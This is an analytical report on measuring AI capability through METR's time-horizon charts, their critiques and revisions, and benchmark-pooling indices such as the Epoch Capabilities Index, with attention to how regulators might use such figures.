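A time horizon does not measure how long an agent can run. For a thousand-hour task, METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. A thousand one-hour maths problems would not count, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time.

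An employer can't hand a model every task shorter than its horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR cannot measure horizons at that level. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

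METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as requiring real-time coordination with others or rationing of a limited resource. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After accounting for task length, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, which suggests that the horizon overstates models' ability to do office work more than it overstates their rate of improvement. But this evidence doesn't cover tasks that would score above 8, which include much professional work.

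Passing an automatic test is also easier than satisfying a colleague. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real faults in public software projects, with tests that check each repair. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study which found that maintainers of such projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

A measure has construct validity if it captures what people take it to measure. Readers take METR's chart to show how capable AI systems are at software work, which depends on whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, say this reading requires that the tasks represent real work, that one number for ability and one for difficulty are enough to predict results, and that human time means the same thing from task to task. They assume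 these conditions hold and test whether human time predicts difficulty and whether it does so equally well for tasks of every length.

Nguyen and Fithian use item response theory, a family of methods behind many school examinations. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, based on who answered which questions correctly. METR's method borrows from this theory but uses the time a task takes humans in place of an estimated difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, then plot it against human time, allowing the line to curve.

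This is how they found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes described earlier. For a model with a three-minute horizon, tasks that take people ten or twenty minutes are hardly harder than three-minute tasks, so a slight improvement raises its horizon to about 30 minutes. A system with a 15-minute horizon is therefore barely better than one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks of any length.

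The bent line predicted held-out results better than a straight one on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian tried, although most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They also found that an agent's repeated runs at a task agree more often than METR's method assumes. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% are. Six runs therefore provide much less evidence than six independent runs would.

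One of Nguyen and Fithian's results supports METR's chart. When they plotted each system's estimated ability directly, on a suitably stretched scale, the points fell almost exactly on METR's published horizons, closer than their own corrected horizons did. The chart may therefore be a very good record of ability, with slightly wrong labels on its axis between 2 and 30 minutes. This would matter little to someone reading the trend, but a rule that specified a number of minutes in that range would be poorly supported.

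Frontier models passed the flat stretch some time ago, and for the strongest systems the straight and bent lines give nearly the same horizons. A regulator should still expect the problem to return. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks, once written, should continue in a straight line. If tasks of 40 to 160 hours turned out to be about equally hard for AI, a small improvement would look like two doublings of the horizon and might trigger a threshold that the legislator had meant for a much larger improvement.

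### Beyond software

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, using nine existing benchmarks for which METR could find or estimate how long the tasks take people. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system, measured in a different way, took about 20 months to double.

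These figures are rough because many of the benchmarks publish only an overall score for each model, which isn't enough to determine both α and β, so METR assumed its usual slope of 0.6. But the differences between domains are too large to be an artefact. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people succeed about 73% of the time and take a median of 112 seconds. Epoch AI noted that the best systems scored only a little over 40%. The same systems could extract facts from texts that would take most people days to read. A law that referred to "a time horizon of eight hours" would therefore have no definite meaning unless it named the tasks.

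Time horizons aren't meaningful for every kind of work. METR treats the measure as meaningless when more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25, because human time then barely affects success. For example, questions about long videos aren't much harder than questions about short ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its horizon above 1,000 minutes, even though the model hasn't mastered anything that takes a person 17 hours. Price didn't work as a measure of difficulty either, since o1's success on freelance programming jobs had no significant relation to what the jobs paid.

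*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, reports the largest test outside software. The researchers gave 41 language models more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of each job judged whether a manager would accept the answer without edits. The models succeeded 60% of the time overall, and their success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length. On the logarithmic scale, the slope was −0.27 per tenfold increase, compared with −1.08 when the same team analysed METR's data. In 11 of the 22 groups of occupations, the slope was not statistically significant.

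Converted to METR's units, a slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase in task length is about 0.08 per doubling, a third of the minimum that METR requires. The formula still produces a very short doubling time. Between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%, which raises the log-odds by 0.44, or about 0.03 a month. Since doubling the task length lowers the log-odds by only 0.08, the horizon doubles in less than three months. Mertens and colleagues report 2.7 months, which is much faster than METR's original trend, even though success rose by only ten percentage points in over a year. They warn that an almost flat curve can yield an extremely short doubling time with virtually no added automation, and they prefer to track success rates, which are clearly the better series for a labour ministry.

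Researchers have not yet established why the two data sets differ so much. When Mertens and colleagues left out METR's very short tasks, METR's slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99. Mistakes in the reported task times could flatten a curve, but the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. The team thinks the most likely cause is the kind of task. Subject matter can't be the whole answer, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was only −0.29. The format probably plays a part. Each model had to answer from a single prompt in no more than 700 words, and a job that takes a person a week may lose most of the steps that depend on earlier ones when condensed that far. An agent in METR's tests has to complete all of those steps without a fatal mistake.

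### The dispute over the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart has so many flaws, which are so likely to compound, that no meaningful conclusion can be drawn from it. No model in the original study passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks have solutions on the public internet, so models could have learned them in training.

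METR has since tested a version of this second complaint. It counts 34 of the 228 tasks as public. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from a handful of RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry attributes the drop to the model being unusually good at that type of problem. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from the previous winter, had made a similar point about the original suite, counting just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the frontier moved during 2025.

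Witkin mainly criticizes the human completion times. METR recruited its professionals largely through its staff's contacts and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour with bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task could win the largest bonus, so most people earned more by going slowly. The professionals were also new to the material. In recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On a few real faults in METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

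Kwa accepts much of this in a January note that responds to critics in general and doesn't mention Witkin. Kwa agrees that top engineers would be faster and that other reasonable conventions for timing people could change the horizons by more than a quarter. METR's priority was to apply one convention consistently. Barry's later analysis also supports Witkin on the direction of the error. In a noisy data set, long time estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. One attempt to correct for this cut the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

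METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than the level, and that the doubling time stays the same if every task time is off by the same factor. Witkin replies that the size of the error varies between tasks. A specialist might save little time on a two-minute task but most of the time on an eight-hour one, in which case the true horizons have grown more slowly than the chart shows. Uneven errors probably changed the rate in one of METR's own analyses. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified seemed to double about every 70 days, which Kwa and colleagues suspect is too fast because the time estimates for the easiest tasks were too low.

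If the estimated human times for long tasks are too high, time horizons have grown more slowly than the chart shows. GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was about 2 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6's, seven years later, was 12 hours. That is 14.4 doublings, or one every 5.8 months. If the short times are exactly right and the long ones are 18 times too long, the worst ratio METR saw between contractors' and maintainers' times, there would be 4.2 fewer doublings and the doubling time would be 8.2 months. Growth would still be exponential and fast, so Witkin goes too far in dismissing the whole chart.

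The estimate of the recent rate is much less robust. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours six months later, which is two doublings at three months each. If METR overstates the human time for 12-hour tasks by a factor twice as large as for 3-hour tasks, one of those doublings disappears and the doubling time becomes six months. Too few of the long tasks have measured human times to rule this out. METR acknowledges that a systematic error in the long tasks could lead it to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025, an observation it credits to Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham.

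Timing more people on these tasks could settle much of this dispute. A reader commenting on the article in Transformer suggested that critics write down concrete predictions. Researchers could easily test Witkin's by paying specialists a fixed fee to do the same tasks and checking whether completion times fall by a larger factor on the long tasks than on the short ones.

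## What happens to a series when its tasks run out or its method changes

METR changed its time-horizon series three times in 2026. In January it enlarged the task suite and moved to new testing software, in March it corrected an error in the analysis, and in November it introduced a second suite because the best models had nearly exhausted the first. Any long-running series will probably need similar changes, and METR's case illustrates how they can affect the results.

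### The January revision

For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and changed 53. The new total was 228, including 102 original tasks left unchanged. The suite needed longer tasks because most of those behind the original results took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR then retested 14 of the 33 models on its chart. Some of the others were no longer available.

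On the old suite, horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. On the new one they doubled every 131 days, which METR called "20% more rapid". The same revision looks larger or smaller depending on the measure:

| Measure | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |
| Doublings per year | 2.2 | 2.8 | +26% |
| Growth factor per year | 4.6 | 6.9 | +49% |

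METR's figure matches the percentage fall in the doubling time. But "more rapid" suggests an increase in the growth rate, which rose by 26% (165 divided by 131 is 1.26). A rule that responds to faster growth would have to specify whether it uses the doubling time or the growth rate.

The models did not change between the two calculations, so the revision is a series break, a jump or bend caused by a change in how the series is measured. The 131-day figure could still be right, since a suite with more long tasks may be a better instrument. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* took the revision as confirmation that progress had sped up, but acknowledged that the faster trend could be an artefact of the tasks METR chose.

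### Why one link factor fails

The usual remedy for a series break is splicing, which means joining the old and new versions by means of a period or set of models measured under both. In the simplest form, a statistician works out a link factor from the overlap and multiplies all the earlier values by it:

link factor = new value ÷ old value

spliced value = link factor × old value

Multiplying the old values by a link factor moves the old part of the line up or down on a logarithmic chart without tilting it, so the old doubling time stays the same. The method works if the change affects every value in roughly the same proportion. One of ErnestScribbler's alternative analyses, which counts the failed human attempts that METR leaves out, comes close to this, raising the horizons by 28 to 47%. With a link factor of 1.37, no spliced value would be off by more than about 7%.

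METR's new tasks had a much less even effect:

| Model | New estimate ÷ old estimate |
|---|---|
| An early GPT-4 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 1.55 |

Suppose a retired model had a horizon of one hour on the old suite. Its estimated horizon on the new suite is 39 minutes using GPT-4's ratio of new to old horizon, and 93 minutes using GPT-5's. The two estimates differ by a factor of 2.4, or more than five months of progress at the new rate. An average of all the models' ratios would be wrong for most of them. A ratio that rises with the horizon would not help either, because Claude Opus 4.5 has a longer horizon than GPT-5 but a smaller ratio.

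Some of this variation is chance. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the March note by Alexander Barry, estimates that the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is often a factor of 2 in either direction. The variation also has a structural cause, because GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes lies in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found, where a slightly different set of tasks can change the estimate a lot. There is no reason to expect a link factor taken from GPT-4 to suit a model with a horizon of several hours.

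The uneven ratios also explain why the doubling time changed. The revision lowered the estimate for GPT-4, near the start of the period, and raised the estimate for GPT-5, near the end, which made the trend line steeper. A single link factor could not have reproduced this change, because multiplying every estimate by the same number leaves the doubling time as it was.

For the long-run trend, METR combined the old estimates for models from before 2023 with new estimates for later ones. A line through this hybrid series gives a doubling time of 196 days. Keeping the old estimates unchanged amounts to applying a link factor of 1 to the early models, whereas a factor based on the early GPT-4 would be 0.65. Using 0.65 would shorten the doubling time only to about 187 days. GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out almost seven years apart, which is 12.6 doublings at 196 days each, and lowering the starting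 point by 35% adds just 0.6 of a doubling.

A bigger problem is that the hybrid trend averages a slow early period with a fast recent one. At 196 days per doubling, horizons grow by a factor of 3.6 in a year, compared with 6.9 at the rate since 2023. An official who used the hybrid figure to plan for the coming year would give a lot of weight to models from 2019. The figure is close to the 207 and 212 days of METR's earlier studies, but that is weak confirmation because all three calculations use the same old estimates for the early models.

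### Separating the software from the tasks

METR changed the tasks and the testing software at the same time, so either could have moved the estimates. To separate the two effects, METR ran models on the same tasks under the old and new software. A consistent gap between the two sets of scores would have to come from the software. In its warning about the revised trend, METR pointed to the tasks rather than the software.

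The same kind of check works for scaffolds. A commenter on the post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that METR compared its own scaffolds with two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and found no significant difference. Without that comparison, a critic could have blamed any surprising result on an outdated scaffold.

### The March correction

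On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curve for each model. Instead of choosing the curve purely for its fit to the results, the software maximised

10 × (fit to the results) − β²

where β is the slope of the curve, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation, and they use it to stop estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. Here it made every curve slightly too flat, and Barry writes that there was no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero.

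A flatter curve moves the 50% point towards longer tasks for a strong model and tends to move it towards shorter tasks for a weak one. Suppose a strong model passes 80% of two-hour tasks and the suite has few tasks much longer than that. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, its success rate falls to 50% at 9.9 hours. With a slope of 0.55, it falls to 50% at 11.5 hours, so an 8% error in the slope adds 16% to the horizon. The effect tends to reverse for a weak model because most of the evidence comes from tasks longer than its horizon.

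The error therefore lowered the early part of the series and raised the recent part, which exaggerated the growth. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the 131-day rate, so it hardly affects a forecast. But it could easily reverse a legal decision that depends on a threshold. If the threshold were 12 hours, a model measured at 14 hours in February could have dropped below it in March, to 11.2 hours.

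METR didn't need a link factor for this correction because it had kept the results of every run and could apply the right formula to both old and new models. The January revision was harder because new tasks require new runs, which are impossible for models that their developers have withdrawn.

### When the tasks run out

The mistake in the formula mattered most for the newest models because they were close to the limit of the suite, where there is little data for fitting the curve. Saturation is less obvious with time horizons than with benchmark scores, because scores stop at 100% and horizons have no maximum. METR's formula gives a horizon even for a model that fails very few tasks, but a reliable estimate of the 50% point needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. No task in version 1.1 takes people more than 30 hours, so if a model's 16-hour horizon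 doubled, it would be longer than every task in the suite.

The longest tasks also had the least reliable human times, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Barry calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4, so a task estimated at 20 hours might take 5 hours or 80. By Barry's calculations, taking the geometric mean of three people's times would narrow the factor of 3 to about 1.8, but that can't be done for a task nobody has completed.

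To test how much task times above eight hours affected the horizons, Barry treated every longer task as an eight-hour task. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. The long horizons therefore can't be due mainly to greatly exaggerated times for the longest tasks.

Cotra, who works at METR, said in March that the benchmark was nearly saturated and that the exact figure for Claude Opus 4.6 shouldn't be taken literally. METR had already reached the same view in its report for December to February, within weeks of releasing the enlarged suite. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate. On 8 May, 99 days after announcing version 1.1, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with the notice about measurements above 16 hours.

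The new suite arrived on 20 November, six months after the notice. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they more than tripled in that time. A regulator with a trigger set at a 24-hour horizon would have had no defensible reading for those six months, when the best models may well have been crossing that threshold.

Longer tasks are slow and expensive to make. Another commenter on the *bigger boat* post says that METR spent several researcher-years on the human times for HCAST and RE-Bench, and that these are still incomplete. The commenter expects the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially. If the frontier time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles ten times in three years. To last that long, a suite would need tasks about a thousand times longer than the longest in version 1.1, or around 30,000 hours, which is 15 years of one person's work. A series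 that relies on human time must either keep adding tasks or change what it measures.

### The November suite

In November, Kinniment and colleagues published a post whose full title ends "and are getting harder to measure". They introduced Time Horizon 2 (TH2), a suite with much longer tasks, and supplemented the time horizons with METR's own capability index. They also tested models on work that a program can't mark.

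The 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports spans the old and new suites. Most of the human times in TH2 are estimates, so the evidence for the newer part of the trend is weaker. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 40-hour working week takes 1.7 doublings. If METR's estimates for the long tasks were all twice too high, the true final horizon would be 20 hours, and more than half of that growth would disappear.

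The errors could also go the other way, and the earlier data suggest that exponential growth would continue, so the rapid growth is probably real. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside plots of difficulty against human time, especially when a suite adds longer tasks, because the plots would show any new flat stretch. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

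Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. In one, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. But the scores have improved. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

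A likely reason for the difference is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. A suite made only of automatically scored tasks therefore concentrates on the work where models improve fastest. Adding longer tasks of the same kind would let the measured trend keep rising, but it would not show whether models had become better at choosing a research direction, an ability that matters a great deal for predicting whether AI could automate AI research.

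Judgment tasks have also been a poor basis for a long series so far. METR has few of them, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the November update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. A grade such as "borderline above the bar" has no unit, and graders' standards may rise as they get used to better work. METR could check for this by mixing old submissions with new ones, without labels, and seeing whether the old ones get the same grades as before.

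METR (2026) had already moved towards smaller sets of hard tasks in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, including a dataset of rated conceptual arguments and a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Five hard tasks can inform that judgment, but they are far too few to fit a curve of success against task length. An agency might reasonably want both kinds of evidence, and should keep them separate.

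### Keeping a series usable through revisions

METR's experience supports running the old and new versions side by side before the old one stops working, as official statistics agencies do when they replace a survey. The overlap should include both weak and strong models, because the ratios in January ranged from 0.65 to 1.55, and testing only a few models of similar ability would have hidden this spread. These runs are best done as early as possible, while developers still offer the older models. If the ratios are uneven, the agency should publish two separate lines with the overlap marked, since a spliced line would look more precise than the data allow.

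A revised suite should also keep some anchor tasks, which stay the same from one version to the next. METR's 102 unchanged tasks could serve this purpose, and comparing models on those tasks alone would show how much of a change in results came from the rest of the suite. Once the best models pass all the anchors, those tasks can no longer measure progress at the frontier, so each new version needs some hard tasks that can become anchors for the next one. An agency could commission those tasks when the best models' horizons reach, say, a quarter of the longest human time in the suite. At the present rate, the horizons would reach the longest task about seven months later.

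Every published value needs a version number. METR labels its two earlier series 1.0 and 1.1, but an FAQ answer on its live page still gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, which is the version 1.0 value. The version 1.1 value is about three hours. A rule with a threshold of two and a half hours would have covered GPT-5 under version 1.1 but not under 1.0, so its drafters would have to specify which version applies and what happens when a new one replaces it.

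The old series should also stay available. METR still shows version 1.0 of its chart, with models from 2019 to November 2025, and keeps a dated list of updates. A company or a court could use these, along with the published data and code, to work out what the chart showed on the day of a decision and whether a later correction would have changed the decision.

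## Indices that pool many benchmarks

METR had to start a new version of its chart when the old tasks became too easy for the best models. A capability index can avoid this problem. It gives each model a single score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks, and statisticians can retire old benchmarks and add new ones while keeping the same scale. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single benchmark can track progress over a long period. But their useful lives overlap, so statisticians can use the results of models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one to estimate how much harder the new one is.

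### Joining two tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published the method behind the best-known index. It resembles item response theory, but it uses a model's overall score on each benchmark, not its answers to individual questions. The formula is

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The steeper the slope, the narrower the range of capability over which scores climb from near zero to near 100%.

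Suppose each of three models has taken an easy test or a hard test, and only model Y has taken both. Both slopes are 1, and the easy test's difficulty is set to 0. Solving the formula for C − D gives the natural logarithm of score/(1 − score).

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 27% | – | −1 |
| Y | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Z | – | 73% | 5 |

Y's 88% on the easy test places it 2 units above that test, and its 12% on the hard test places it 2 units below that one, so the hard test has a difficulty of 4. Z is 1 unit above the hard test, at 5. X and Z are therefore 6 units apart, although they never took the same test. Neither test alone could have measured that gap, since Z would score 99% on the easy test and X would score less than 1% on the hard one.

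Z's position depends entirely on Y. If Y had scored 18% on the hard test, the difficulty would drop to about 3.5 and Z's capability to about 4.5. The hard test's slope matters even more. If it were 2, the gap between Y and Z would be 1.5 units instead of 3, and one linking model isn't enough to determine the slope. This is why Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

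### The trend and its checks

The study covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and others from outside sources whose set-ups vary. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the scores. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty, or stretching the whole scale, would fit the scores equally well, so Ho and colleagues fixed one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

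On this scale the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 (2.09) to GPT-5 (2.65). To give the units some meaning, the researchers related them to METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models the two data sets shared and keeping the rest for checking:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of just under 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of 3 hours, both close to METR's figures. A rise of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which means a doubling about every 4.1 months. (The paper's main text gives "around 5 months".)

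The trend stayed similar when Ho and colleagues varied the method. Across 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Anchoring the scale to a different benchmark changed the results very little. Including models with fewer test results left most estimates similar but produced more outliers.

The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less certain. Few models do well on these benchmarks yet, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and the researchers think their method overestimates the benchmarks' difficulty.

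### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI runs a continuously updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Staff look for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, according to the scores page, *Epoch Capabilities Index*. They have also added older tests to extend the range of difficulty. Every test must give a score between 0 and 1, which rules out leaderboards that rank models by head-to-head votes.

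The ECI originally gave each model a single best-fitting value. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the change to a method that produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. The published ECI is the average of a model's range. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that a model is included only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about capability.

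Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

The slopes indicate how long a benchmark is likely to remain useful for comparing frontier models. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same estimated difficulty, but a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, ARC-AGI would distinguish between frontier models for about eleven months and WeirdML for about two and a half years.

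Epoch AI estimates model scores and test difficulties together, so a new result can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Suppose a fourth model in the earlier example scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Its results imply a difficulty of 3 for the hard test, whereas Y's implied 4. The best compromise is 3.5, so Z's score falls from 5 to 4.5 without Z being retested.

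Readers can check how much this matters in practice because the 2025 paper lists its estimates for 17 well-known models. The two anchor models were 0.84 units apart in that paper and are 20 ECI points apart now, so one old unit equals about 24 points.

| Model | 2025 estimate | Converted to ECI | ECI in Epoch AI's 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 139.8 | 141.8 |
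| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3-mini | 2.29 | 141.4 | 141.5 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

None of the other 15 models' scores changed by more than 2.4 points, or about two months of progress, despite new data and a new statistical method. The scores were more stable than METR's estimates in its January revision, which raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. The ranking of models with similar scores was less stable. Among the four models in the middle of the table, o3-mini fell from first to last and Claude Opus 4 rose from third to first. A rule covering any model that scored above o1 would have excluded Claude Opus 4 under the old estimates and included it under the new ones.

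### METR's and the companies' versions

The MCI is METR's index accompanying Time Horizon 2, and Kinniment and colleagues describe its statistical method in an appendix. Readers can check the two measures against each other, although agreement would be weaker evidence if both relied on the same test runs.

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an entry in a third party's online notes on Anthropic's safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company puts internal and external benchmarks on one scale. According to the notes' entry on Epoch AI, the data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link the internal tests to the external ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI. Because most of the tests are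 private, nobody outside the company can redo the calculation.

METR examined this index, the AECI, in a review of Anthropic's rate of progress. METR warned that the results might not reflect progress on broader, less well-defined work, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

Google DeepMind's published contribution is the Rosetta Stone paper. It funded the paper, and two of the five authors work there. Epoch AI describes the ECI as an independent product to which it holds full rights.

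### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the August 2026 essay that raised the comparison with degrees Celsius, Lewis mainly argues against treating any capability measure as what statisticians call an interval scale, one with equal steps. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can show, roughly, which of two models is better, but argues that they can't show by how much. On this view, the equal steps of the ECI come from its formula, much as the equal steps of IQ come from fitting test results to a bell curve.

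A rise from 85% to 95% on a benchmark counts as three times the gain of a rise from 50% to 60% under the logistic curve, but as an equal gain under a straight line. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well as the curve did. Their data therefore could not show whether the rise from 85% to 95% was the bigger improvement.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since another curve would mostly change the gaps between similar models, not the broad trend. The bigger worry is that benchmarks change along with the models, because designers want tests that separate the current models. If AI progress were stalling while each new test covered a narrower range of ability, scores could keep climbing. The formula can allow for this by estimating each test's slope, but only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the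 same shape, shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the results determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

The same argument applies to time horizons. The ECI rises in a roughly straight line while horizons grow exponentially, but Lewis regards the two as essentially the same chart with a transformed vertical axis. Ho and colleagues' formula converts one into the other. If hours were the true measure of capability, the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all earlier progress combined, which few people would accept.

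Lewis is right about what the data can establish, so an official can't conclude from the ECI alone that AI improved twice as much this year as last, or that a ten-point rise deserves the same response wherever on the scale it occurs. The argument also complicates claims that progress has sped up, such as Epoch AI's finding of acceleration on three of four measures, including the ECI.

Comparisons that don't change when the index's scale is stretched are still sound. One example is a model's lag behind the frontier, because it is measured in months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 with an ECI of 157.3. The frontier had passed that level in March with GPT-5.4 Pro, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. The 90% interval for its score, 154.7 to 159.7, corresponds to a lag of roughly three to seven months.

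Comparisons with a named model, such as "more capable than GPT-5", also remain usable because they need no unit. The EU's legal definition of high-impact capabilities makes this kind of comparison with the most advanced models. Such comparisons work best when the models' scores are far apart. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but each score has an interval more than 5 points wide. With the Bayesian method, Epoch AI can compare two models by counting how often one scores higher across the plausible sets of values. A regulator could require, say, a 95% chance that one model is ahead before treating it as more capable.

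Researchers can also estimate how much training compute later models need to match an earlier one. Ho and colleagues grouped models of similar capability and found that compute requirements fell by a median factor of about ten a year. Estimates for different groups ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400, so the comparison is valid in principle but very noisy.

### Choosing benchmarks and training for them

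A single score hides differences between models. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general ECI, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Which model is ahead therefore depends on the mix of tests, and Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. The score also depends on how developers group questions into benchmarks, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double the weight of its questions. Analysing individual questions would avoid this, but only overall scores are available for many benchmarks.

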